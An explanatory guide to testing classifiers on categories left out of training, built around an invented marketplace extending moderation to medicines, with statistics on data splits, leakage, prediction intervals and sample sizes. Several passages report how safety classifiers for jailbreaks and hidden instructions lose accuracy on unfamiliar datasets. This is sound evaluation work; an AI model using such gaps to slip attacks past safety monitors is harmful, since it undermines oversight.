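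The researchers divided the objects in five ways. The first split was random, so it could put cups in training and mugs in the test. For the second, a chatbot listed pairs of similar objects, and the researchers kept both members of each pair in training. For the third, they put the objects with the closest lookalikes in training. For the fourth, they grouped objects with similar embeddings into clusters and put each cluster entirely in training or entirely in the test. The fifth and strictest split used 53 broad groups chosen by people, such as containers, and no group could appear in both training and the test.

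The scores below are for two of the image models. They are based on F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The researchers subtracted the F1 that random guessing would achieve.

| How the researchers split the objects | SigLIP | Swin-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Similar pairs kept together | 43.7 | 42.0 |
| Closest lookalikes in training | 42.8 | 39.2 |
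| Whole clusters kept together | 39.9 | 34.3 |
| Whole broad groups kept together | 32.1 | 25.1 |

The second split changed little because the chatbot's pairs covered only 12% of the objects. Separating only the obviously similar objects is not enough to make a test category unfamiliar. The large drop in the last row may be partly due to different shares of positive examples in training and test. The researchers found it hard to keep those shares equal because the broad groups were so big.

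The marketplace can grade its own categories in a similar way. It turns every listing into an embedding and measures how far each furniture listing is from the nearest listing in the other five categories. It repeats this for the other held-out categories, then measures how far each unlabelled medicine listing is from the nearest listing in any of the six. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of neural networks that write programs, uses nearest-neighbour distances to check that its hard test sets are far from the training data.

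Suppose the median distance is 0.12 for clothing, 0.15 for furniture, 0.27 for supplements and 0.29 for medicines (invented figures). Clothing and furniture are near categories, and supplements are the best stand-in for medicines. If medicines were at 0.45, every held-out category would be an easier problem than medicines, and the marketplace should merge categories until at least one held-out group is about as far away as medicines are.

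The embeddings should preferably come from a different model than the classifier being tested. Fircă and colleagues built their clusters from Swin-V2 embeddings, and classifiers using Swin-V2 lost 8.9 points on that split, compared with 5 or 6 for the other three models. The shared model may not have caused the larger loss, since Swin-V2 also lost the most on the broad groups, which people chose.

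Distance doesn't measure how much the rule changes between categories, so someone who knows the laws for both supplements and medicines should grade that separately.

An existing hierarchy can also supply the grades of distance, but a more distant test can be harder for other reasons. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian and colleagues, 2017) tested whether image classifiers could name classes for which they had no labelled pictures in training. The best method named 9.26% of pictures correctly when the classes were two steps from the training classes in a standard hierarchy, and 2.29% when they were three steps away. But the farther test had 7,678 possible classes and the nearer one had 1,509, so random guessing would also have been right about a fifth as often.

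A test on cases extremely far from the training data reveals weaknesses, but it doesn't forecast performance on new categories, which rarely consist only of the cases a model has learned least about. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), researchers tested hate speech detectors on posts from regions of the models' internal representations that were scarce in training. With the harsher of two methods of splitting the data, F1 for hateful posts from Reddit was mostly between 0 and 25%.

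### Training, tuning and setting the threshold

Developers tune a classifier by trying different settings, such as the length of training, and keeping the best. They must do this without the held-out category, because they won't have labels from a truly new category to tune on.

Nor should they tune on an ordinary split of the remaining categories, which would favour settings that suit familiar cases. It is better to hold out a second category for tuning. Xian and colleagues did this with a set of 50 animals, of which they used 27 for training, 13 for tuning and 10 for the test. The marketplace has too few categories to set some aside permanently, but it can rotate them:

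```
write down the claim, the categories and the limits
for each category C:
    rest = all source categories except C
    remove from rest any near-duplicates of cases in C
    for each setting s:
        for each category V in rest:
            train on rest without V, using s
            score the cases in V
    keep the setting with the best average result
    t = lowest threshold with a false positive rate
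        of at most 1% on the V scores for that setting
    train on all of rest, using the chosen setting
    score the cases in C and flag those above t
    record recall and false positive rate for C
report every C, and the worst
```

With ten settings, the marketplace would train 300 classifiers to choose the settings and six more to produce the results. Fomin's simple classifiers each took minutes to train, but he warns that this much training could be impractical for methods that retrain a language model. In that case, the marketplace could tune on a single category in each round, which takes 66 classifiers in all.

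Published tests don't always keep tuning separate from the held-out category. In *LOKI*, the researchers trained a first model and then a smaller one that learned from it. In each round, they chose the best version of the first model by its error on a tenth of the test data, which came from the held-out category. They did not train on those queries, but the choice used labels that nobody would have for a new type of scam. It is unclear how much this raised the scores.

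Fomin had to choose a layer of the language model and a word position from which to take his classifier's inputs. For his main model he kept a conventional choice, although another did slightly better. For the three other models he chose by the average score on the held-out datasets, so those results are probably a little high. Choosing separately for each dataset could inflate the results far more. On HarmBench, accuracy was 43% at one position and 65% at another, while on a collection of malicious emails it was 71% at the first and 29% at the second.

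The decision threshold should be set without labels from the held-out category. The best threshold for Fomin's classifier ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on a third. Using 0.5 everywhere instead lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others. If he had reported each dataset at its own best threshold, no operator could have matched the figures, because finding that threshold requires labels from the new category.

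The marketplace's live classifier removes listings that score above 0.8, but a retrained classifier's scores may be distributed differently, making 0.8 strict in one round and lax in another. The rule for choosing the threshold should therefore stay fixed across rounds, even if the threshold changes. In the pseudocode, the threshold is chosen to target a 1% false positive rate on the tuning categories, which leaves some room below the 2% in the claim.

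### Reporting every category

The marketplace then sets out each category's results beside its grade.

| Held-out category (invented figures) | Grade | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Near | 91% | 0.8% |
| Furniture | Near | 88% | 0.9% |
| Toys | Near | 86% | 1.1% |
| Electronics | Far | 83% | 1.4% |
| Cosmetics | Far | 81% | 2.6% |
| Supplements | Far | 62% | 1.2% |

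The classifier does not meet the claim, because it misses too many forbidden supplements and removes too many lawful cosmetics. A report of only the averages, with recall of about 82% and a false positive rate of about 1.3%, would suggest that it does. The supplement result is the worst and also the most relevant here, because supplements are the category most like medicines.

An average over all listings can hide even more, because large categories dominate it. Xian and colleagues describe a method whose published accuracy was 84.7% when every picture counted equally. Its accuracy fell to 82.0% when they gave each class the same weight. In Fomin's data, large collections of easy, harmless text pull the overall difference between the two kinds of test towards zero. The report should therefore also give the number of forbidden and lawful cases in each category, so that readers can judge whether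 a poor result could be due to chance.

If a system must work out which category a case belongs to before it applies a rule, the test should include the old categories as possible answers. One method that Xian and colleagues tested correctly named 59.9% of pictures of new animals when it could choose only among the ten new animals, but only 16.8% when the 40 familiar animals were also possible answers. A marketplace classifier with the same weakness might treat most medicines as supplements and apply the wrong rule, even if it could apply the medicine rule correctly.

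### Leaks between training and test

The classifier can learn about the held-out category even if the training data contains none of that category's listings. Near-duplicates are the simplest case, since sellers often copy one description into several categories. The marketplace should compare the text and photos of the held-out listings with those of the training listings and remove near-duplicates from the training data.

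Fomin found an exact-duplicate rate of 10.5% between his datasets. All the duplicates were innocent texts, such as common instructions and email headers. He argues that removing them would, if anything, widen the difference between the ordinary test and the held-out one. That seems right, because when he left out one dataset, copies of some of its texts remained in the others. The false positive rates he measured may therefore be slightly too low.

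Shared sources are harder to remove. Fomin merged two datasets before testing because both used identical wording to tell a chatbot to guard a password. He also trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a simple baseline. The texts evidently often carry marks of their source, although this doesn't prove that the safety classifier relies on them.

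To prevent such a leak, the marketplace could exclude every seller who appears in the held-out category from that round's training data. This would make the test more realistic if most medicine sellers will be new pharmacies, but too hard if existing supplement sellers will add medicines to their range.

Annotators' habits can also affect the score. Suppose the same two employees labelled all six categories and both tended to forbid any listing with a title in capital letters. The classifier would learn this habit, and its resulting decisions would match the labels in every held-out category. Pharmacists labelling medicines may not share the habit. Having different people label at least a sample of each held-out category would show how much of the score depends on the original annotators' habits.

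### Pretrained models

Most classifiers now start from a pretrained model, which another developer has trained on a large general collection. That collection may include the held-out category.

Xian and colleagues found this problem throughout research on zero-shot learning, the task of recognising classes without labelled examples. Researchers commonly started from a network pretrained on 1,000 classes of photographs. In a standard test, six of the ten supposedly new animals, including the leopard and the giant panda, were among those 1,000 classes. In another test, seven of the 12 supposedly new classes were among them.

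All 13 methods did worse on new animal tests built without the overlap, with accuracy falling by between 9 and 28 points. On a set of bird species, where only one of the 50 test classes had overlapped, no method's accuracy changed by more than 4 points. The overlap had also distorted comparisons between methods, since the one that ranked second on the old tests came seventh on the new ones.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the overlap, because a new test also has different classes, which may be easier or harder. In the test where seven of 12 classes had overlapped, nine of the 13 methods scored higher after the correction. But the consistent fall in scores on the animals is still hard to explain without the overlap. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) reports the same problem for programs that recognise actions in videos, and also proposes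 a test without shared classes.

Large language models make this correction almost impossible. Xian and colleagues could check a list of 1,000 names, but the developers of a language model rarely publish everything it trained on, and nobody can cleanly remove a subject such as furniture from text collected across the web. A marketplace that builds on such a model can keep its own labelled furniture listings out of training, but it can't remove what the model has already learned about furniture from other text. It should therefore describe its results as applying to categories without labelled examples.

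The test can still be useful, because the live system would benefit from the same general training, which almost certainly included text about medicines and pharmacy law too. The result becomes misleading if the training text covered the held-out categories much better than the target domain. For example, the text may cover furniture and common medicines well but contain nothing about a drug approved after training ended or a scam invented last month.

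The problem is worse if the model was trained on the test cases and their answers. This could have happened with Fomin's datasets, which are all public. His search for duplicates compared the datasets only with one another, so it would not have caught this. The marketplace's listings are public too, but its moderation labels probably aren't. The marketplace can reduce the risk by testing on listings posted after the model's training cutoff. If recall is much lower on these than on older listings of the same kind, memorization probably inflated recall on the older ones.

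### A worked design: Shieldstral

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety classifier that takes a piece of content and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The classifier turns the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a score and flags content that scores above 0.5. Because operators can write their own questions, its developers wanted to know how well it applies rules missing from its training data.

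They trained it on public safety datasets and on generated examples organised into 73 narrow categories. For the test, they wrote a separate taxonomy of 52 categories with different names and boundaries. Hate and harassment has 15 categories in the training taxonomy and four in the test taxonomy, while crime is one group in training and three in the test. No narrow training category exactly matches a narrow test category.

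A language model created test cases by rewriting a harmless text in two ways, so that one version broke the rule in question and the other broke a neighbouring rule. For the question about physical violence, for example, one version described physical harm and the other a kidnapping. The classifier had to flag only the first, so it couldn't succeed by flagging everything unpleasant. A second language model checked the labels. The developers used different language models and starting texts for the final test set than for the training data, so the classifier couldn't benefit from a familiar writing style. They also fixed the wording of every question in advance.

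The version of the classifier trained only on public data had a precision of 90.8% but a recall of 46.0% on a separate validation set. Adding the generated examples raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 75.9%. F1 rose from 61.1% to 84.4%, which looks like a clear improvement.

The false positive rates, calculated from the published figures, look much worse. A version without safety training flagged nothing and was right on 37.8% of cases, so 37.8% of cases must have deserved no flag. This implies that the false positive rate rose from under 10% to about 50%, although the innocent cases were unusually difficult because each broke a neighbouring rule. An operator whose claim included a maximum false positive rate would have rejected the version with the higher F1. The developers then blended several versions, which lowered the false positive rate to about 13% with a recall of 85.7%.

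The validation set came from the same language models as the classifier's generated training data, which might have inflated its validation score. There is no sign of this, since the blended version had a higher F1 on the final test set (91.3%) than on the validation set (88.7%).

In the final results, F1 was 92.2% on espionage and 95.3% on terrorism, but 74.4% on state security, the broader category that contains both. The classifier was apparently worse at judging a vague rule than the specific rules within it.

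*Shieldstral* tests how well its classifier handles new definitions of familiar harms, so it isn't a strict held-out category test. Ten of the 12 broadest test groups have a loose counterpart in the training taxonomy. That taxonomy has no separate group for drug crimes, but the paper lists them as covered by the general crime group. For the marketplace, a similar test would be redrawing the rules for supplements, which is an easier task than adding medicines. A stricter version would remove everything about one group, such as environmental harm, from the training data and then test on that group. Even then, nobody outside the company that built the underlying language model could be sure what the model had learned about the subject in pretraining.

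### Three comparators

A recall of 62% on supplements is hard to interpret by itself, because supplements might be unfamiliar to the classifier or difficult for anyone to classify. The marketplace can find out which by comparing the result with three other results.

| Invented figures | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split, all six categories | 90% | 1.0% |
| Classifier trained with supplement labels, tested on supplements | 78% | 1.2% |
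| Held-out test on supplements | 62% | 1.2% |
| Present human moderators, on supplements | 70% | 0.5% |

The generalisation gap is the difference between the scores on the ordinary split and the held-out test, here 28 points. A classifier trained with labelled supplements reaches only 78%, so about 12 of those points reflect the difficulty of supplements and 16 reflect the lack of labels. The marketplace could therefore gain roughly 16 points by labelling cases from the new category before extending the system.

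The comparison is only fair if the other conditions match. The classifiers should be tested on the same supplement listings, and the one trained with supplement labels shouldn't have more training data overall. Fomin acknowledges that his dataset-by-dataset comparison of the two kinds of test used different pools of cases. For one dataset, the ordinary test had 27,728 cases and the held-out test had 10,114.

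*LOKI* uses a related comparator, the best result any model could have achieved. In the held-out tests, 12% of the results for the model's top 20 shopping queries were scam sites, compared with 30% for medical and pharmacy queries. A perfect choice of queries would have reached 19% and 39%, so the model achieved 63% of what was possible in shopping and 77% in medicine. By this measure it did about 1.2 times as well in medicine, although the raw rate was 2.5 times as high.

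The third comparator is the marketplace's current process. Its moderators should judge the same listings at their normal speed, with their usual tools, and without seeing the reference labels. Specialists should supply those labels. If the marketplace currently reviews such listings only after a customer complains, the test should measure that process. In the invented table, the moderators catch more forbidden supplements than the classifier and wrongly flag fewer permitted ones, so replacing them with the classifier would increase both kinds of error.

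Between the classifier and the moderators, one often has better recall and the other a lower false positive rate. The marketplace can then adjust the classifier's threshold until its false positive rate equals the moderators', and compare only their recall. Fomin used this method to compare his classifier with other software, but not with people. At a false positive rate of 3%, his classifier caught 60.4% of hidden instructions, and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 27.4%. For openly harmful requests, his classifier caught 63.9% and LlamaGuard 97.4%. Matching false positive rates helps to compare two processes, but the marketplace should still judge its written claim at the threshold it chose without using data from the held-out category.

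## How many categories and cases the test needs

A held-out category test on six categories produces six scores, and its sample size is six because the marketplace's claim is about categories absent from training. Whether the marketplace labels 200 forbidden listings in each category or 20,000, it observes only six cases of its training method handling an unfamiliar category.

School research has the same problem. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes a study in which researchers test many children in each of several classrooms, then must predict the result of a child from another classroom. Children in the same classroom tend to be alike, so testing more of them reveals little about other classrooms.

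Suppose the marketplace improves its classifier and repeats the held-out test, with 200 forbidden listings in each category.

| Held-out category (invented figures) | Caught, out of 200 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Toys | 188 | 0.94 |
| Clothing | 186 | 0.93 |
| Cosmetics | 182 | 0.91 |
| Furniture | 180 | 0.90 |
| Electronics | 178 | 0.89 |
| Food supplements | 136 | 0.68 |

In total, the system caught 1,050 of 1,200 listings, or 87.5%. The usual formula, which treats the listings as 1,200 independent cases, gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 89%. That interval is far too narrow for a claim about new categories. Even among the six categories tested, only electronics has a recall within it.

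### Two levels of variation

The scores differ for two reasons. Some categories really are harder than others, and chance determines which of a category's listings end up in the test. The recall measured on category *i* is therefore

*y*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the true recall, which the marketplace would find if it could test unlimited listings from that category, and *e*ᵢ is the chance error. The true recalls vary around a mean *μ* with variance *τ*². The chance errors have a variance *σ*², which is roughly *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* for *n* forbidden listings per category. With *K* categories, the variance of the average score is

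*τ*²/*K* + *σ*²/*K*.

Labelling more listings reduces only the second term, whereas adding categories reduces both.

The six invented recalls have a standard deviation of 0.097, or a variance of about 0.0095. Chance accounts for only about 0.0005 of that variance, and real differences between categories account for the rest. The standard error of the average is 0.097/√6, or 0.040. If the marketplace labelled a hundred times as many listings from the same six categories, the standard error would fall only to 0.039. If it spread the same 1,200 labels over 12 categories that differed just as much, the standard error would fall to 0.029. Labelling 69 listings from 69 different categories would measure the average about as precisely as labelling 1,200 listings from six.

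Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this kind of model to benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying language models. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark had tested the models with only two or three sets of surrounding software. For rankings meant to hold across many kinds of task, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The same arithmetic applies to recall, although these projections are for rankings.

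Any two of the marketplace's six classifiers share four of their five training categories, so their scores aren't fully independent. The model above ignores this dependence. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, includes a correlation for overlapping training sets when it analyses repeated tests on one dataset. Six scores are too few to estimate such a correlation well, so the intervals below are approximate.

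### An interval for the seventh category

A 95% confidence interval for the mean is the average score plus or minus *t* standard errors. The value of *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from a few scores. For six scores *t* is 2.57, so the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.98.

This interval is for the average recall over many new categories, but the marketplace is adding only one, so it needs a prediction interval, the range in which recall on one new category should fall. The derivation assumes that recall across categories follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

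1. The new category's score differs from *μ* with variance *τ*² + *σ*².
2. The average of the *K* old scores differs from *μ* with variance (*τ*² + *σ*²)/*K*.
3. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to (*τ*² + *σ*²)(1 + 1/*K*).
4. The marketplace doesn't know *τ*² + *σ*², so it uses *s*², the variance of its *K* scores, and the multiplier *t* with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom.

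The prediction interval is therefore

average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*K*).

For the invented scores, this is 0.875 ± 2.57 × 0.097 × 1.08, or about 0.60 to 1.15. Since recall can't exceed 1, the marketplace's recall on a seventh category will probably be between about 60% and 100%.

Testing more categories would have limited benefit. With the same average and standard deviation, 20 categories would raise the lower end of the prediction interval to 0.67, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.68. Adding categories shrinks the confidence interval for the average towards a single point, but it doesn't reduce the variation between categories, so the result for the next one remains uncertain.

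Prediction intervals of this kind are common in medicine, where researchers pool studies of the same treatment. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a version that predicts the true effect in a new study, leaving out that study's chance error and using *K* − 2 degrees of freedom. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the choice of *t* distribution ad hoc, and *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) uses *K* − 1. Using *K* − 2 in the formula above would lower the marketplace's result only from 0.60 to 0.58.

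### The logit scale

An upper end of 1.15 is a sign that a bell curve doesn't suit a score with a ceiling. Analysts often convert such scores to logits first:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A logit can take any value, and converting it back always gives a number between 0 and 1. If the marketplace calculates the interval on the logit scale and converts the ends back, it gets 0.54 to 0.98. The upper end is now below 1, and the lower end is worse than before.

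*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (Snell, Ensor and colleagues, 2017) tested the choice of scale by simulating 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, so that almost no chance error remained. The AUC was often skewed across studies, especially when the predictors worked much better in some studies than in others, and the logit scale made its distribution much closer to normal. The paper didn't test recall, but recall is a proportion, and *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, used logits because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8.

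*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) offers another option, which is to model the number of right answers directly. It uses a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own true accuracy between 0 and 1, and the number of right answers depends on that accuracy and on chance. This also reduces the influence of tasks with very few questions.

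No scale fixes the main problem, which is that five of the marketplace's categories scored between 0.89 and 0.94 and the sixth, supplements, scored 0.68. If the marketplace had never sold supplements, the other five scores would have given a prediction interval of 0.85 to 0.98 on the ordinary scale, and supplements, once added, would have scored far below it. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) warns that the narrow intervals in its own results reflect how similar its five datasets happened to be and aren't evidence of a large sample.

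Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, used simulations to compare the published methods for calculating prediction intervals from between three and 100 studies. With few studies, the most reliable method was a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many possible values for the new study from the fitted model. In one scenario with five studies, its 95% intervals covered 95% of true effects on average, but about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99%, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. An operator with five or six categories will therefore usually get an interval that is too wide and occasionally one that is much too narrow, and can't tell from the scores which it is.

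The reliability of the intervals also depends on the number of listings per category. Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, found that the method of Higgins and colleagues worked well when studies were of similar size and differed much more than chance would explain. With seven studies, the 95% intervals contained the new effect 94.9% of the time when the between-study variance *τ*² was ten times the within-study variance *σ*², but 89.0% of the time when the two were equal. The marketplace's *τ*² is about 18 times its *σ*² with 200 forbidden listings per category, but the two would be about equal with only ten.

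### Why the average misleads

The average of 87.5% is above the claimed minimum of 80%, but it could be the same even if many categories failed. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of medical trials, one of eight real trials with consistent results and one of 80 invented trials with widely varying results, some in opposite directions. Both sets give the same average effect and confidence interval, but a doctor would draw very different conclusions from each.

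Mátrai and colleagues reanalyzed seven trials of an antidepressant. On average, the drug improved patients' scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.57 points more than a placebo did, with a confidence interval of 2.17 to 4.97. The widest prediction interval ran from an 8.1-point benefit to a 0.94-point harm, so the drug might do nothing for some groups of patients even though the average benefit was clear.

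An operator can also estimate what share of new categories would miss the minimum. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* proposes a similar measure, the expected share of comparable studies with a meaningful benefit or harm. Under the assumptions of the first prediction interval, the chance that a seventh category has a recall below 80% is about one in four. On the logit scale, it is about one in five.

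These figures are still calculated as if medicines were a random seventh category, although the marketplace knew before the test that medicines most resemble supplements. Its best single guide to medicines is therefore the recall of 0.68 on supplements, not the average of 0.875, which toys and clothing raise. One category is very weak evidence, so recall on medicines could be well above or below 0.68, but the results don't support a forecast of 0.875.

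### Two checks without a bell curve

The first check is for an operator whose classifier passes in every held-out category. Suppose a share *q* of all possible categories would fail. The chance that *K* randomly chosen categories all pass is (1 − *q*)ᴷ. The largest *q* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*K*).

The second check compares a new category's score with the lowest score among the *K* old categories. If there are no ties and the categories are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely, each of the *K* + 1 categories is equally likely to score lowest. The new one therefore scores below all the old ones with probability 1/(*K* + 1), whatever the distribution of scores.

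| Held-out categories | Share that could still fail if all of them pass | Chance that a new category scores below the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 17% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 19 | 15% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 2% |

An operator whose system passes all five tests can't rule out that nearly half of all categories would fail. The marketplace's system failed on supplements, one of the six categories tested, so by the same reasoning its failure rate could be as high as 58%.

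Drug-safety analysts approximate the first formula with the rule of three. If none of *n* patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators require the rule and that it also applies to subgroups, such as age groups. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts it to samples above 30. For five categories, the rule gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%, so operators should use the exact formula. They can also choose another confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small early trials. At 80% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate after six passes out of six is 24%.

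The second check has a precedent in a survey of 22 countries. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* uses the lowest and highest country results as a prediction interval. With *K* countries, its coverage is (*K* − 1)/(*K* + 1), which is 21/23 or 91% for this survey. The researchers first pull each result towards the average to remove the spread that chance adds. For the marketplace, this adjustment would move supplements only from 0.68 to about 0.69.

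The probability 1/(*K* + 1) is exact if a single classifier scores all *K* + 1 categories and was trained on none of them. The marketplace's 14% is approximate because leave-one-category-out testing uses a different classifier for each category.

If the claim is about whole new product types, an operator can't reach 59 categories by splitting furniture into chairs, tables and lamps, because the furniture scores would probably all be similar.

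### Prediction sets for grouped data

Conformal prediction applies a similar ranking argument to individual cases. The system returns a set of answers, such as "forbidden", "lawful" or both, which should contain the right answer for a chosen share of cases, say 95%. The ordinary method requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) points out that a case from a new group doesn't meet this condition if the data contain several cases from any one group.

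Lee and colleagues adapt the method to such data. For the marketplace it would work like this:

1. Train the classifier on some categories and set *K* others aside for calibration.
2. For each calibration listing, measure how badly the classifier's output fits the right answer.
3. Give each calibration category a total weight of 1/(*K* + 1), however many listings it has, and put the remaining 1/(*K* + 1) on an infinitely bad fit.
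4. Find the lowest cutoff that has at least 95% of the weight at or below it.
5. For a new listing, return every answer whose misfit is no greater than the cutoff.

With fewer than 19 calibration categories, more than 5% of the weight lies at infinity, so the cutoff is infinite. The system then returns "forbidden or lawful" for every listing, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. Even if the marketplace could use all six categories for calibration, it could get a finite cutoff only for coverage of up to 6/7, or 86%.

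This guarantee is also an average over new categories. The sets could contain the right answer for every listing in nine categories and for only half the listings in a tenth, and coverage would still be 95%. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee that suits an extension better. Under it, the sets have a stated probability of containing the right answer for at least a chosen share of the cases in the new category. One of the paper's methods leaves out each category in turn, finds the cutoff that would have covered the chosen share of its cases, and takes one of the highest of these cutoffs. With six categories, the stated probability again can't exceed 86%.

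In experiments on brain chemistry and species recognition, leaving out one environment at a time tended to give smaller prediction sets when there were few environments, while a single split worked better when there were many. The sets could be larger than necessary, but a little data from the new environment helped shrink them. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) also allows for some early observations from the new group. Even a few dozen medicine listings labelled by pharmacists could therefore make the marketplace's results from other categories more useful.

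### How many cases each category needs

The number of cases in each held-out category determines how precisely the operator can estimate the score there. If the true recall were 90%, the system would have a 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, chance of catching 29 forbidden listings out of 29. If it does catch all 29, the operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that recall in that category is above 90%. Showing recall above 80% takes 14 listings without a miss, and showing recall above 95% takes 59.

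These are minimums because they assume no misses, and a good classifier will often miss at least one listing. One with a true recall of 92% would catch all 29 listings only about 9% of the time. A larger test can allow for misses, since catching all but one of 46 listings, or all but two of 61, also supports a recall above 90%. The marketplace needs about 140 forbidden listings to estimate a recall of around 90% to within five percentage points.

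The test would also need 149 lawful listings, with none wrongly flagged, to support the claim's 2% limit on false positives. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of lawful listings would pass only about 22% of the time.

Forbidden listings usually take the most work to collect. If a hypothetical 5% of listings break the rules, the marketplace must label about 580 random listings to find 29 forbidden ones. If 1% do, it must label about 2,900. Searching for suspicious listings takes less work, but it may turn up mainly the obvious violations, which are also easy for the classifier to catch.

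An operator with a fixed labelling budget should therefore test as many categories as it can, with enough cases in each for a usable score. Chance widens the spread of the marketplace's scores by about 11% with 50 forbidden listings per category, and by about 3% with 200. Beyond 200, the money is better spent on another category, if there is one.

### Whether the categories are exchangeable

All these calculations assume that the new category is exchangeable with the old ones. Higgins and colleagues describe exchangeability as a judgement that the effects may differ but nobody can say in advance which will be larger. That judgement is wrong if people already believe that a known feature matters, though Higgins and colleagues suggest that the effects may still be exchangeable after allowing for that feature. The marketplace could use only electronics, cosmetics and supplements, the categories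 graded as far from the rest. This comparison would be more relevant but nearly useless, because three scores give a prediction interval from 0.19 to 1.

Lee and colleagues also require the cases within each category to be exchangeable. A seller who learns which words trigger removal and stops using them breaks this requirement, even in an old category.

The order in which an operator adds categories is likely to make every figure above too optimistic. Operators have good reasons to automate the easiest categories first, since the labels are cheap and mistakes do little harm. The remaining categories are then harder than those in the test.

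The marketplace can check its own history for this pattern. In the invented example, it opened with toys and clothing, then added furniture, electronics, cosmetics and supplements, in that order. In 12 of the 14 pairs of categories added at different times, the later category has the lower recall. If the order were unrelated to difficulty, a decline at least this consistent would occur only about 4% of the time. The marketplace would add medicines next, so it should treat the 14% chance of a recall below 0.68 as an underestimate.

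It can also check whether medicine listings are further from the training data than any of the six held-out categories were. But if all seven categories are exchangeable, the new one will be the furthest 14% of the time by chance. With so few categories, a test of this kind can't reject exchangeability at the usual 5% level, so a result that isn't statistically significant is no reason for reassurance.

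An operator that wants standing permission to add categories can do better by testing a random sample of them. The marketplace could list the 40 product types that it might add (an invented number), choose 19 at random, label some listings from each and test one classifier on them. Because the choice was random, the chance that a randomly chosen type from the other 21 scores below the lowest of the 19 is 5%, ignoring ties. This wouldn't make the forecast for medicines valid, because the marketplace chose medicines deliberately.

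## How large the drop has been in published tests

Researchers who test classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of cases have reported results ranging from a steep fall in accuracy to a slight improvement. In one study, accuracy on a collection of malicious instructions fell by 25 percentage points when the researcher left that collection out of training. In another, accuracy on unfamiliar websites fell by only two or three points. The studies used different classifiers, held out different kinds of cases, drew their data from different sources and counted errors differently. An operator needs to know these details before using a published figure as a guide to extending a system to a new domain.

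### A large drop on malicious instructions

Fomin used 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the texts were malicious. His classifier's AUC was 0.996 on an ordinary split and 0.912 when he held out one dataset at a time, a drop of 8.4 points. One minus the AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random innocent text above a random malicious one, so this chance rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

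The classifier takes a language model's internal numbers as input, so he repeated the test with three other models. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Language model | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, held-out datasets | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
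| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, which is too far from 16.5 to be a rounding error.)

All four versions scored within 0.003 of one another on the ordinary split, so that test did not reveal that two of them would lose about twice as much as the others on unfamiliar data. The larger models did better, but a version based on a model with 70 billion parameters had a held-out AUC of 0.910, slightly below the one with 8 billion.

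The drop also varied widely between datasets. Six had an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each dataset with and without training on it. On jayavibhav, a collection that mixes jailbreaks with innocent text, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On safeguard, another mixed collection, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. On deepset, it fell 2.5 points, but the test set had just 116 cases, so chance could explain the whole drop.

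Accuracy also fell on innocent texts. On the Enron dataset, which consists entirely of ordinary business emails, it dropped from 99.2% to 82.6% when that kind of text was missing from training. The false positive rate therefore rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A marketplace that worried only about missed violations would overlook this risk. Lawful medicine listings may be as unfamiliar to its classifier as forbidden ones.

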